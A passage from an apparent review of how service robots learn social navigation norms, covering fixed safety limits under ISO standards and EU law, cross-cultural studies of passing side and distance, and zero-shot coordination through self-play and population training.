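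At blind corners, where the robot could not see people from a distance, no version was clearly better, and participants disagreed about what they wanted. Some preferred the robot to keep moving normally, and gave way to it themselves. Others felt safer when it stopped, slowed down or changed lanes, because this showed that it had noticed them. All of them worked for the same company and had lived in Japan for at least a year, so the robot could not have inferred a person's preference from their nationality or place of work. It also had no time to learn that preference, because each person came round the corner only moments before meeting it.

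Teaching a robot also takes effort. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants answered 25 questions about a robot's navigation in each of three interfaces, which took about an hour including questionnaires. Someone who lives with a robot might accept that, but a nurse who shares one with sixty colleagues has little reason to. If only a few people correct the robot, it will learn their preferences and apply them to everyone else.

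Even a willing teacher may ask for something that bothers other people, such as a surgeon who tells the robot to hurry with her samples. In the system that turns statements into weights, one user's wishes set both the robot's speed and its distance from people, so it would brush past patients in the corridor who had no say. Malle and colleagues' scheme could represent the patients' expectation of more room as a norm with its own force, but someone would have to decide how much one surgeon's wish counts against it. The hospital could let users control whatever affects only them, such as how high an arm carries their mug, and let the ward as a whole decide passing distances. Speed is harder to assign because it affects both the surgeon and the patients.

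People also change their behaviour to suit the robot. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model how a pedestrian guesses the robot's intention *g* from its movement *s*:

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(s, g′)/λ)

C is the cost of that movement to a robot with that intention, the sum covers all possible intentions, and λ is the pedestrian's inattention. If drifting left has a cost of 1 for a robot that means to pass on the left and 2 for one that means to pass on the right, an attentive pedestrian (λ = 1) is 73 per cent sure that the robot means to pass on the left, and a distracted one (λ = 5) is only 55 per cent sure.

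Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot's movements signalled which side it would pass on rather than its destination, especially if it updated that side in response to the person. They also rated the robot more competent and less demanding. In a second study with another 45 people, clear signalling helped even distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

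Encounters go more smoothly when robots and people adjust to each other, but the robot learns less from them. In the corridor calculation, a move to the right was four times as likely from someone who intended to pass on the right as from someone who did not. If the robot has already drifted towards one side, people will move to the other whatever they had intended. The ratio then falls towards one, and the robot can infer almost nothing from the move about what they would have preferred. Pedestrians already step aside for delivery robots that rarely move first, and a robot could mistake this for a preference. To tell the difference, it would have to give way early now and then and see whether people still stepped aside.

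## The case for safety limits that learning cannot change

A robot that sometimes gives way or passes on a different side to see how people react is experimenting on them. Safety engineers want to know before the first experiment that none of these experiments can injure anyone. Before anyone uses the machine, they list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each injury is, add protection and test it. The result applies to the machine as they assessed it.

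Learning can make a robot's safety assessment out of date. ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robot installations (ISO, 2025), defines a robot application as a machine comprising the robot, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. By this definition, when a robot rewrites its task program, the application is no longer the one that engineers assessed. The arm that Losey and colleagues built changed its weights after every push, so its owner might need a new assessment several times an hour.

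An injury-free record is a poor substitute for a safety assessment because it takes so long to build. Suppose a hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that its robots seriously injure someone less than once in a million hours. It would need about three million hours of operation without a serious injury, because robots that caused one every million hours on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of running that long without causing any. A hundred robots working round the clock would take almost three and a half years to reach that total. Strictly, the count would restart with every change in what the robots had learned.

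Engineers solve this by dividing the robot into a learned part, which can go on changing, and a small fixed part, which enforces the safety limits and which the learned part cannot alter. They then assess the robot on the assumption that the learned part may issue any command. If the robot is safe even then, nobody has to reassess it when it learns something new, and a careless or malicious teacher can make it rude but not dangerous. Advocates of the other four approaches can accept this, since it lets a robot keep learning after its makers have sold it.

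### Keeping enough distance to stop

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, lists the three kinds of collaboration carried over from that specification: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance from people, or the robot may touch people, but only gently.

The second kind is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. The protective distance, *S*, is the shortest one at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it:

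S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + v_r × t_s / 2 + C

The first term is how far the person travels, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (t_r) and brakes (t_s). The second is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before it starts braking. The third is the robot's stopping distance if it brakes at a constant rate, which makes its average speed while braking half its initial speed. *C* adds allowances for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensors detect it and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

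The values below are illustrative. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds. It takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second and 0.1 seconds to stop from 0.25 metres per second.

| Distance in metres | Person walks at 1.6 m/s, robot moves at 1.0 m/s | Person walks at 1.6 m/s, robot moves at 0.25 m/s | Person runs at 2.5 m/s, robot moves at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
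| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Allowances | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Protective distance** | **1.09** | **0.56** | **1.45** |

Suppose the robot has learned that people in the hospital's old wing pass each other at 0.8 metres. At full speed it must stay at least 1.09 metres from a walking person, but at 0.25 metres per second it is allowed to pass at 0.8 metres. If it brakes as hard as in the first column, it can pass at that distance at any speed up to about 0.65 metres per second. The robot can therefore follow the local norm by slowing down, and the engineers could set the limit without knowing the norm.

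The engineers did have to assume how fast people move. If they assume that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, the robot starts to react when a running nurse is 1.09 metres away, and she reaches it while it is still moving at about 0.2 metres per second. Most of the force in that collision would come from her own speed, but the robot would still have failed to stop before contact, as the formula was meant to ensure. The engineers could guard against runners by assuming 2.5 metres per second for everyone, but the robot would then have to slow down or stop for people who were not putting themselves at risk.

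ISO 10218-2 covers only workplaces where the public has no access or little reason to be present, and where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products and service robots that the public can approach. Its annex on separation distance is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, but it was not written with patients, visitors or children in mind. A robot carrying linen around a hospital would more likely come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. According to ISO, a revised edition was awaiting formal approval in June 2026.

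### Limiting the force of contact

A robot that stops whenever someone comes near can't hand that person a cup. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes the same complaint about humanoids, whose main value lies in touching things. The alternative is power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below the level that would cause pain or injury.

ISO distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body against something, from transient contact, a brief blow from which the body can recoil. For a blow, a simple model treats the body as a spring. All the energy of the impact goes into compressing it, which gives a peak force of

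F = v × √(μ × k)

Here *v* is the speed at impact, μ is the effective mass of the robot and the body part together, and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. With an illustrative effective mass of 10 kilograms and stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a robot strikes with a force of 500 newtons at 1 metre per second and 125 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. If the assessment set a limit of 150 newtons, the robot could move at no more than 0.3 metres per second wherever it might hit someone. Padding that cut the combined stiffness to a quarter would halve the force at a given speed, and so double the permitted speed.

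Among unfamiliar people, this method has an advantage over keeping a distance because the robot doesn't have to see a person or predict her movements. The limit holds even if she backs into the robot. However, the method is slow. IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, relaxes control-system requirements only for a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

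A robot using low force can still injure someone if it is holding something sharp or hot. ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. This is partly why ISO 10218-2 avoids the term "collaborative robot": engineers can show that a particular application is safe for collaboration, but not that an arm is safe whatever it does. If the assessment covered carrying mugs at any height, an arm that learns to carry them lower is still within it. Learning to fetch scissors would take the arm outside that assessment, even if its speed and force limits stayed the same.

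### Filters that correct the learned controller

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors. It checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a safety limit. The crudest filters cap the speed or cut the power. A more gradual kind uses a control barrier function, which is a number *h* that engineers define so that it is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

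ḣ ≥ −α × h

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with a positive *h* and always satisfies the condition therefore never crosses the limit.

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, *h* = *d* − 0.5. When the robot moves straight towards the person at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, so with α = 1 per second the condition becomes *v* ≤ *d* − 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from two metres away, 0.5 from one metre and 0.1 from 60 centimetres. If the learned controller commands 1 metre per second at a distance of one metre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5, the nearest permitted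 value. A command of 0.3 at the same distance passes unchanged.

The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works. It holds for a network retrained on bad recordings, a language model that has misread the scene, or a controller that issues random commands. Testing the learned controller could not provide such a general assurance, which is the main attraction for many engineers.

The guarantee depends on the model behind it. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly and measures *d* perfectly. Engineers can allow for braking by subtracting the stopping distance from *h*, but a wet floor lengthens that distance, and the proof doesn't cover a wet floor unless the model includes it. The person may also move. If she walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from one metre away, the robot can meet the condition only by backing away at 1.1 metres per second.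 If a wall behind the robot prevents this, the guarantee no longer holds.

Speed and separation monitoring is less demanding, since the robot only has to stop before a person reaches it. However, a filter based on worst-case assumptions about everyone's behaviour can leave the robot unable to move in a crowd. If the filter relies on a learned model of human behaviour to avoid this, it is no longer independent of learning.

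The filter also needs data on where people are, and extracting this from camera images usually requires a trained network. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Nvidia's Amit Goel describes a "safety brain" and a "functional brain" that need to exchange information often. Nvidia's system interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. This should reduce needless stops, but it makes the fixed part larger and harder to assess, with far more for engineers to check than in a laser scanner that detects only whether something is within a metre.

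### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, turns much of the engineers' argument into law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some older guides give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected, as a table by IBF Solutions shows. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale.

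The Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six higher-risk categories that an outside body must assess. One covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. A network that detects whether a person is in the way would probably fall into this category, while one that only chooses the side on which to pass would appear to fall outside it if a separate, fixed component keeps the protective distance. Manufacturers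 therefore have a commercial as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of their safety functions.

The rules changed again in July 2026, when the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements apply directly. Without this change, a robot whose vision system detects people could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, with two sets of technical requirements for the same component. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must now write requirements matching the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until it does, manufacturers may use standards drawn up under the AI Act to show that they comply.

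For up to eighteen months after January 2027, the general safety requirements will apply to machines that learn, but the detailed requirements for AI may not be in place. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that there are also no harmonised standards yet on AI in machinery, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Robots that fall when they stop

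All these methods depend on a stationary robot being safe. This works for a wheeled base, which stays in place when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot falls over. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms, and Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted by Mint, warns that one whose power is cut "can fall over and crush you". The protective distance in the example was 1.09 metres, but a toppling humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit someone well beyond that, so the formula would need another term to account for falls.

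Manufacturers have tried several ways to reduce the danger of a robot falling. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base. The wheeled design seems better for a hospital corridor unless there are stairs, because it removes the hazard and lets the robot stop safely.

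No ISO safety standard yet covers industrial robots that must balance actively. According to the proposal for one, published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026, according to ISO. Mint reports that the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, gave May 2028 as the target and said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. She called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard. The leaders of the American delegation include engineers at Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics, who know the hazards well but whose companies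 sell such robots.

When it appears, the standard will cover only workplaces closed to the public, so a humanoid among patients and visitors will need other rules. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* lists interaction with untrained users among the risks that current standards overlook. China may move sooner. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write at least 100 standards by 2028, covering safety, testing, ethics, interfaces and terminology. The plan, which was open for comment until 23 September 2026, sets how many standards to produce but doesn't specify the limits they will contain.

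Standards for robots' manners are less developed. A working group called HRI4Humanoids wants to develop standard terms and technical specifications for how humanoids use distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gesture, voice and timing. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, is still collecting expert opinion on each of these, and its first question is whether experts agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid. A specification for distance would need either different values for different places or a method for finding them, and the group has published neither.

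## How much of the variation in norms is cultural

A standard that set different passing distances for different places would have to define a place, which could be a country, a hospital or a single corridor. If culture explains most of the variation in norms, engineers can program one setting per culture and choose the right one before delivering the robot. But if the building, the crowd, the individual or the robot's own body explains more, that setting will often be wrong, and staff may still trust it because it seems to be based on local knowledge. S.E.A.G.R., which picks a greeting from the nationality on a badge, depends on culture being the main factor. The "culturally robust" robots that Šabanović and colleagues proposed would not need a setting for each culture.

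Suppose researchers measure how far apart people pass each other at many sites in many countries. They can write each measurement as a sum:

distance = overall average + country + site + situation + (country × situation) + person

"Country" is how far a country's average lies from the overall average, and "site" is how far one building's average lies from its country's. "Situation" covers crowding, corridor width and the type of robot. The term in brackets lets the effect of a situation differ between countries. "Person" covers individual differences. Norms are cultural to the extent that the two terms containing "country" account for the spread in the measurements.

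The share of variation that is cultural depends on what researchers choose to measure, so no single percentage can settle the dispute. If they measured people only in identical empty corridors, most of the variation would come from differences between countries and between individuals. Adding crowds and emergencies would increase the total variation and shrink the countries' share, even if the countries differed exactly as much as before.

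### What people say they want

*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about how a domestic robot should behave in 15 awkward situations, and reported results for six. Respondents rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers varied some details at random, such as whether an emergency was a fire or a burst pipe, which makes it possible to compare the effects of country and context.

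In one scene, a robot that has learned to keep right in a hallway meets someone coming towards it on the same side. Both groups wanted the robot to give way, but Chinese respondents objected less if it stayed on the right. The table shows this and four other results. The percentages are partial η², roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

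| Action | US rating | Chinese rating | Explained by country | Explained by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the right in the hallway | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4% | 7% (whether the person is elderly, disabled or a healthy adult) |
| Enter the bathroom without knocking in an emergency | 5.35 | 4.56 | 4% | 10% (fire or burst pipe) |
| Look up payment details without asking | 3.72 | 4.47 | 4% | Not reported |
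| Judge someone's outfit tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10% | 10% in China, no significant effect in the US (relationship to the owner) |
| Say nothing about a dinner guest's allergy | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39% | Not reported |

When country explains only 4 per cent of the variation, Chinese and American ratings overlap heavily. If the hallway ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would favour staying on the right more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two countries did not differ. Detecting that the person is frail would help a robot in that hallway more than information about which country it is in.

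The highest-rated action differed by country in only two of these five scenes. Americans preferred the robot to enter the bathroom at once, while Chinese respondents slightly preferred it to knock. Americans also wanted an honest opinion of the outfit, while Chinese respondents wanted a tactful one. But when the outfit belonged to a stranger, Chinese respondents rated honesty at 5.61, slightly above the American average of 5.40. A robot set to be tactful with everyone in China would therefore be too tactful about strangers' outfits.

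Country had by far its largest effect in the allergy scene, though both groups thought it best for the robot to tell only its owner. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asian countries and taken less seriously there. If so, the two groups may share the norm of warning a guest in danger and disagree only about whether an allergy is dangerous. In that case, a robot that knew the medical facts should not copy the difference. The researchers told some respondents that the allergy was slight and others that it was severe, so they could have tested this explanation, but they do not report whether severity narrowed the gap.

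Li and colleagues also suggest that China has stricter social norms, which fits the answers about the hallway and the bathroom. It fits the answers about payment less well, because Chinese respondents were more willing to let the robot pay without permission. Age may explain some of the differences too. The American respondents averaged 41 years old and the Chinese respondents 31, and the reported comparisons between countries do not adjust for age.

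A more recent survey found smaller differences on a broader question. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a seven-point scale, acceptance averaged 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. The difference was barely statistically significant, and country accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. On a scale measuring how favourable social norms were towards public robots, both countries averaged 5.04. However, people who accept a robot's presence may still disagree about how it should behave.

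Japanese respondents felt more emotionally threatened than German respondents, with average ratings of 3.19 and 2.38, and country explains about 7 per cent of the variation in these ratings. But on almost every scale with a significant difference, the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint, whether or not the question was favourable to robots. Japanese answers also varied less on most scales. Some of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from how people use a seven-point scale.

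Zeng and colleagues also used a program to infer a likely order of causes from the statistical pattern of the answers. Experience with robots came first in that order, and the Germans had slightly more of it. In Germany, acceptance depended directly on usefulness, interest and a lack of anger, while in Japan it depended on trust, surprise and a lack of fear. Favourable social norms had the same estimated direct effect in both countries. These patterns might help a city decide how to introduce a cleaning robot, but not which side it should pass people on. They also come from answers about a single picture.

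Distance preferences vary within countries as well as between them. Marpally and colleagues cite a large study by Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), which found that the distance people prefer when they interact varies significantly by country, age and gender. Someone who prefers to stand a metre away when talking may still accept half a metre from a stranger squeezing past, so a robot in a corridor also needs evidence from people who are moving.

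### Eight sites in five countries

The largest source of such evidence is probably ACME, for which Marpally and colleagues took robots through crowds at seven university campuses and a science museum. They collected 29.35 hours of data from the robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras. They count seven robot types, although three sites used the same kind, a motorised suitcase that a person guides by its handle. At the other sites, an operator drove the robot remotely and kept as far away as was safe, so that the robot would seem to move by itself.

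| Site | Robot | Robot data (hours) | Overhead data (hours) | Pedestrian paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | Small four-legged robot | 6.54 | 10.01 | 31,848 |
| Miraikan museum, Japan | Suitcase | 7.53 | 12.39 | 21,322 |
| Keio University, Japan | Suitcase | 1.35 | 3.84 | 5,095 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | Suitcase | 1.56 | 2.65 | 1,987 |
| University of Michigan, US | Service robot | 3.20 | 5.10 | 3,728 |
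| George Mason University, US | Wheeled rover | 3.45 | 2.30 | 3,186 |
| University of Bonn, Germany | Small four-legged robot | 2.43 | 7.27 | 4,892 |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | Service robot, 1.33 m tall | 3.29 | None | None |

Nearly three-quarters of the pedestrian paths come from the Singapore campus and the Japanese museum. None come from Spain, so ACME compares how people walk in only four countries.

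### Why programs do worse on ACME

Marpally and colleagues tested five programs that predict where pedestrians will go, all trained on older, mostly outdoor recordings. Each program used 3.2 seconds of a person's path to make 20 predictions of the next 4.8 seconds. Its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest prediction. MoFlow, the best of the five on the older recordings, had an average error of 0.21 metres on those recordings and 0.31 metres on ACME.

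MoFlow's error on ACME's moving pedestrians alone was 0.54 metres. This is the fairer figure to compare with results on the older recordings, which contain few people standing still, because such people are easy to predict. If they add almost nothing to the error, then judging by the figures they make up about 43 per cent of the ACME tests. AgentFormer, a program from 2021, did as well as MoFlow on ACME's moving pedestrians, so MoFlow's small lead on the older data did not carry over.

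Predictors trained on the older recordings are less accurate on ACME. Marpally and colleagues take this to show that predictors generalise poorly across cultures and places, but culture is only one possible reason. ACME also contains museum visitors, people ordering food and very uneven crowds. If culture were the main cause, a predictor trained on people who pass on the right should do worse in Singapore than in Michigan. Marpally and colleagues report a single error figure for all sites combined, so this comparison can't be made.

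Scoring only the closest of 20 guesses also makes this a weak test of cultural knowledge. A program that made 19 guesses to the right and one to the left would score well whenever the person went left, if that one guess was accurate. A robot planning around the other 19 would still move into the person's way.

The results for navigation programs are evidence against a cultural explanation. Marpally and colleagues tested how closely the paths planned by two programs, ViNT and NoMaD, matched paths that people had driven or walked. The training data for both programs included SCAND, the recordings from Austin, Texas. The table shows the average distance between the ends of the planned and real paths.

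| Program | SCAND | MuSoHu | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 0.46 m | 0.83 m | 0.85 m |
| NoMaD | 0.79 m | 1.53 m | 1.44 m |

The programs lost about as much accuracy on MuSoHu, the helmet recordings from Washington DC, as on data from five countries. Differences in scenes, cameras and collection methods seem enough to explain the drop, without any difference in culture. A standard planner with no model of social norms also did poorly on ACME, failing twice as often per minute as on SCAND, mainly because a pedestrian was standing where it had to go.

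### Speed, side and distance

The comparisons between sites are more informative about culture. Marpally and colleagues found that walking speeds varied between sites, but varied little between open areas, wide corridors and narrow corridors at the same site. They conclude that culture and general features of the location affect speed more than layout does. But their explanations for particular sites have little to do with culture. They attribute faster walking in Bonn and Singapore to the outdoor settings of all the Bonn recordings and many of the Singapore ones. They attribute slower walking to crowds at Keio and to visitors stopping to look at exhibits at the museum.

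The best evidence for a cultural difference is the side on which people pass each other. Whenever two moving people came within four metres of each other, the researchers recorded their relative positions when they were closest. People strongly tended to pass on the right in Germany and at all three American sites, despite differences in buildings and crowds. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors. These tendencies match the side on which people drive and support what Marpally and colleagues had first presented as common knowledge.

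The preference for the left was weaker than the German and American preference for the right, and weaker still in corridors only one or two people wide. The Singapore hospital's corridor is just wide enough for two, so a robot that initially assigned a 90 per cent probability to "left" there would probably be overconfident. Crowding may explain the weaker preference, because people in dense crowds often form lanes and follow those in front, so more of their closest encounters are with people ahead or behind.

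Distance seems to depend more on the building than on culture. In Singapore, at the museum and in Michigan, people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in sideways distance to culture, because one "narrow corridor" may be wider than another. In open areas, the distance people kept in front of them was similar in all the countries, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, it was larger in both Singapore and the United States, at around 2.5 metres.

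The evidence therefore gives some support for setting a robot's passing side by country, but very little for setting its distance from people that way. This makes sense if the passing side is a convention, since a national driving rule may help people settle on the same side. People can adjust their distance to the width of a corridor without any national agreement.

### What changes along with the country

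ACME has only one site each in Germany and Singapore. When people there behave differently, the recordings are enough to calculate the sum of the "country" and "site" terms in the formula, but not how much each contributes. Similarly, recordings from one hospital corridor could not be used to separate a distance norm from a preference for the middle of the corridor.

The United States and Japan have more than one site each, which helps separate differences between countries from differences between buildings. People pass on the same side at all three American sites, so differences between American buildings seem too small to account for the contrast with Singapore. Walking speed is harder to interpret, because the pace of visitors in a Japanese museum is a poor guide to the pace of nurses in a Japanese hospital.

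The robots' speech shows how easily a difference in method can look like one in culture. Remote operators in Singapore and Spain could make their robots say "Excuse me", "Please give way" or "Attention, robot here". In Japan, the people guiding the suitcases spoke for themselves and pressed a button to record it. They spoke much less often, although the amount of data was similar. Marpally and colleagues attribute the difference to how people operated the robots. The guides in Japan were good at moving through crowds, and pedestrians responded mainly to them rather than the suitcases. Someone who knew only the countries might instead conclude that robots should be quieter in Japan.

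The robots' size mattered too. "Attention, robot here" came up in a wider range of conditions in Singapore than in Spain, and Marpally and colleagues point out that the Singapore robot was at most 40 centimetres tall. The Spanish robot was 1.33 metres tall, so people in a crowd could overlook the Singapore robot more easily.

### One robot, four arm positions

How close people let a robot come can vary greatly even within one country, with the same robot moving at the same speed. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk straight towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second. Each participant pressed a mouse button to stop the robot when it was as close as they found comfortable. They did this eight times, with the robot's arms in four positions and in two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide.

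With its arms down, the robot stopped an average of 62 centimetres away in the narrow room and 66 in the wide one. With its arms stretched out in front, it stopped about 98 centimetres away in both rooms. If one laboratory had tested the robot in Germany with its arms down and another in Japan with its arms out, the difference of about a third of a metre could have been mistaken for a cultural one.

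People may have been keeping their distance from the nearest part of the robot. The researchers measured from the robot's centre, and the outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres beyond its chest. The stopping distance grew by only 31 to 36 centimetres, so people let the hands come 9 to 14 centimetres closer than they had let the chest come. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the robot's reach from people's reaction to its posture.

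Stopping distances also varied widely between individuals. For the same arm position and room, the standard deviation, calculated from the published standard errors, was nearly half a metre, which is larger than the effect of stretching out the arms. The participants came mainly from one university community and were largely East Asian. Gao and colleagues consider the sample too small and uniform to test the influence of culture.

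The experiment also shows why researchers should distinguish stated attitudes from behaviour. Afterwards, 36 of the 41 participants said the robot's proximity had constrained them more in the narrow room, and comfort ratings were slightly lower there. But the room had no detectable effect on where participants stopped the robot. Researchers using only a survey might have concluded that the robot should keep further away in small rooms, and they would have missed the discomfort if they had measured only stopping distances. Participants could only press a button, but people in a real corridor can also lean away, step aside or leave.

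Gao and colleagues turned the stopping distances into limits for a planner. The limit for each arm position is the distance at which 80 per cent of people would not yet have stopped the robot, which was 0.88 metres with the arms down and 1.47 metres with them stretched out. A robot that has to come within 1.10 metres of someone could approach to 1.47 metres with its arms out, lower them and continue. The model predicts that about 8 per cent of people would stop it at 1.10 metres with its arms down, compared with 36 per cent if it kept them out. The researchers did not test how people react when a nearby robot moves its arms. Still, a robot could use these limits to adjust for its own posture before it needed to know anyone's nationality.

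### Separating the causes

To separate culture from the other causes, researchers would need to use the same robot, with the same posture, speed and task, in the same layout in several countries. They would also need several sites in each country. If each country has *m* sites with *n* people at each, the standard error of the difference between two countries is

√(2 × (σ_site² / m + σ_person² / (m × n)))

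where σ_site is the standard deviation between sites in the same country and σ_person the standard deviation between people at one site. Suppose they are 10 and 50 centimetres. With one site per country and 40 people at each, the standard error is 18 centimetres. Testing 1,000 people at each site reduces it only to about 14, because the difference between the two buildings remains. With eight sites per country and 40 people at each, it falls to about 6, although this needs only 320 people per country. The researchers could then also report how much sites and people vary within each country, and a designer could judge whether a national setting is worth having.

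Such a study should include people who have moved. If Singaporeans living in Michigan pass on the right, the robot should take its convention from the place, and a badge showing their nationality would mislead it. If they keep passing on the left, their background matters as well.

*Bi3* (2026) comes closer to this design than ACME does. It uses the same experiment in the United States and France, with 74 participants in total. Two people and a robot move around a confined laboratory space. The study includes two robots and five navigation programs, and it records people's impressions as well as their movements, so the two can be compared. The effects of country and robot can be separated only if both robots operated in both countries. Even then, if each country had only one laboratory, culture would be confounded with site. Marpally and colleagues plan to use several robots at the same location,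 which would separate robot effects from site effects, but they would still need more sites in Germany and Singapore to separate site effects from country effects.

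## Whether learned coordination carries over to people not seen in training

A hospital robot that has learned the local norms well will still meet people every day who were not in its training data. Working well with them from the first encounter is called zero-shot coordination. Many researchers hope that if a robot trains with enough kinds of partner, a new person will resemble at least one of them. Sceptics reply that people will always do things that no training set contains, partly because they are reacting to the robot itself. Both sides accept that the simplest kind of training fails, and most later methods try to address the cause of that failure.

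### Private conventions

Self-play trains a program by pairing it with copies of itself. It works very well for competitive games such as Go, but in cooperative tasks the copies tend to settle on a private convention, a habit that works only because the partner has it too.

For example, in a simple passing game, two robots meet in a corridor, and each keeps to its own left or right. They score 1 if they get past each other and 0 if they block each other.

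| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **First robot keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the program keeps left with probability *p*. With a copy of itself, its average score is

p² + (1 − p)²

The score is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.52 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.82 when *p* is 0.9. Training pushes the score up, so even a slight lean to one side grows until the program always keeps to that side and scores 1. Which side it settles on is random, so two programs from separate training runs match only half the time, and a pair that doesn't match gets stuck at every meeting. Even a robot with a perfect training score may do no better when it meets a person walking towards it.

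Learned coordination is less likely to carry over to new partners as the number of equally good conventions grows. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents started in the middle of a small grid and spread out to four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves, but only 77 with agents from other training runs.

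Most research on the problem uses Overcooked, the kitchen game in which TALENTS inferred its partner's strategy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the research version, and later papers cite it for the finding that self-play agents struggle with human partners. Its agents are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its recordings of people playing to train human proxies, which are programs that imitate the recorded players and stand in for people in tests.

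Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. The human proxies in their tests learned from only three to five recorded games per kitchen, a small sample of human behaviour. Their self-play agents also developed private conventions. In a kitchen with a ring-shaped walkway, some agents holding an onion in the bottom left corner set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

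### Practising with many partners

The usual remedy is to train with a population of partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced fictitious co-play, which trains several self-play programs from different random starting points and keeps copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new program then trains with all the copies, which exposes it to different conventions and to less skilled partners. Later methods also reward the partners for differing from one another.

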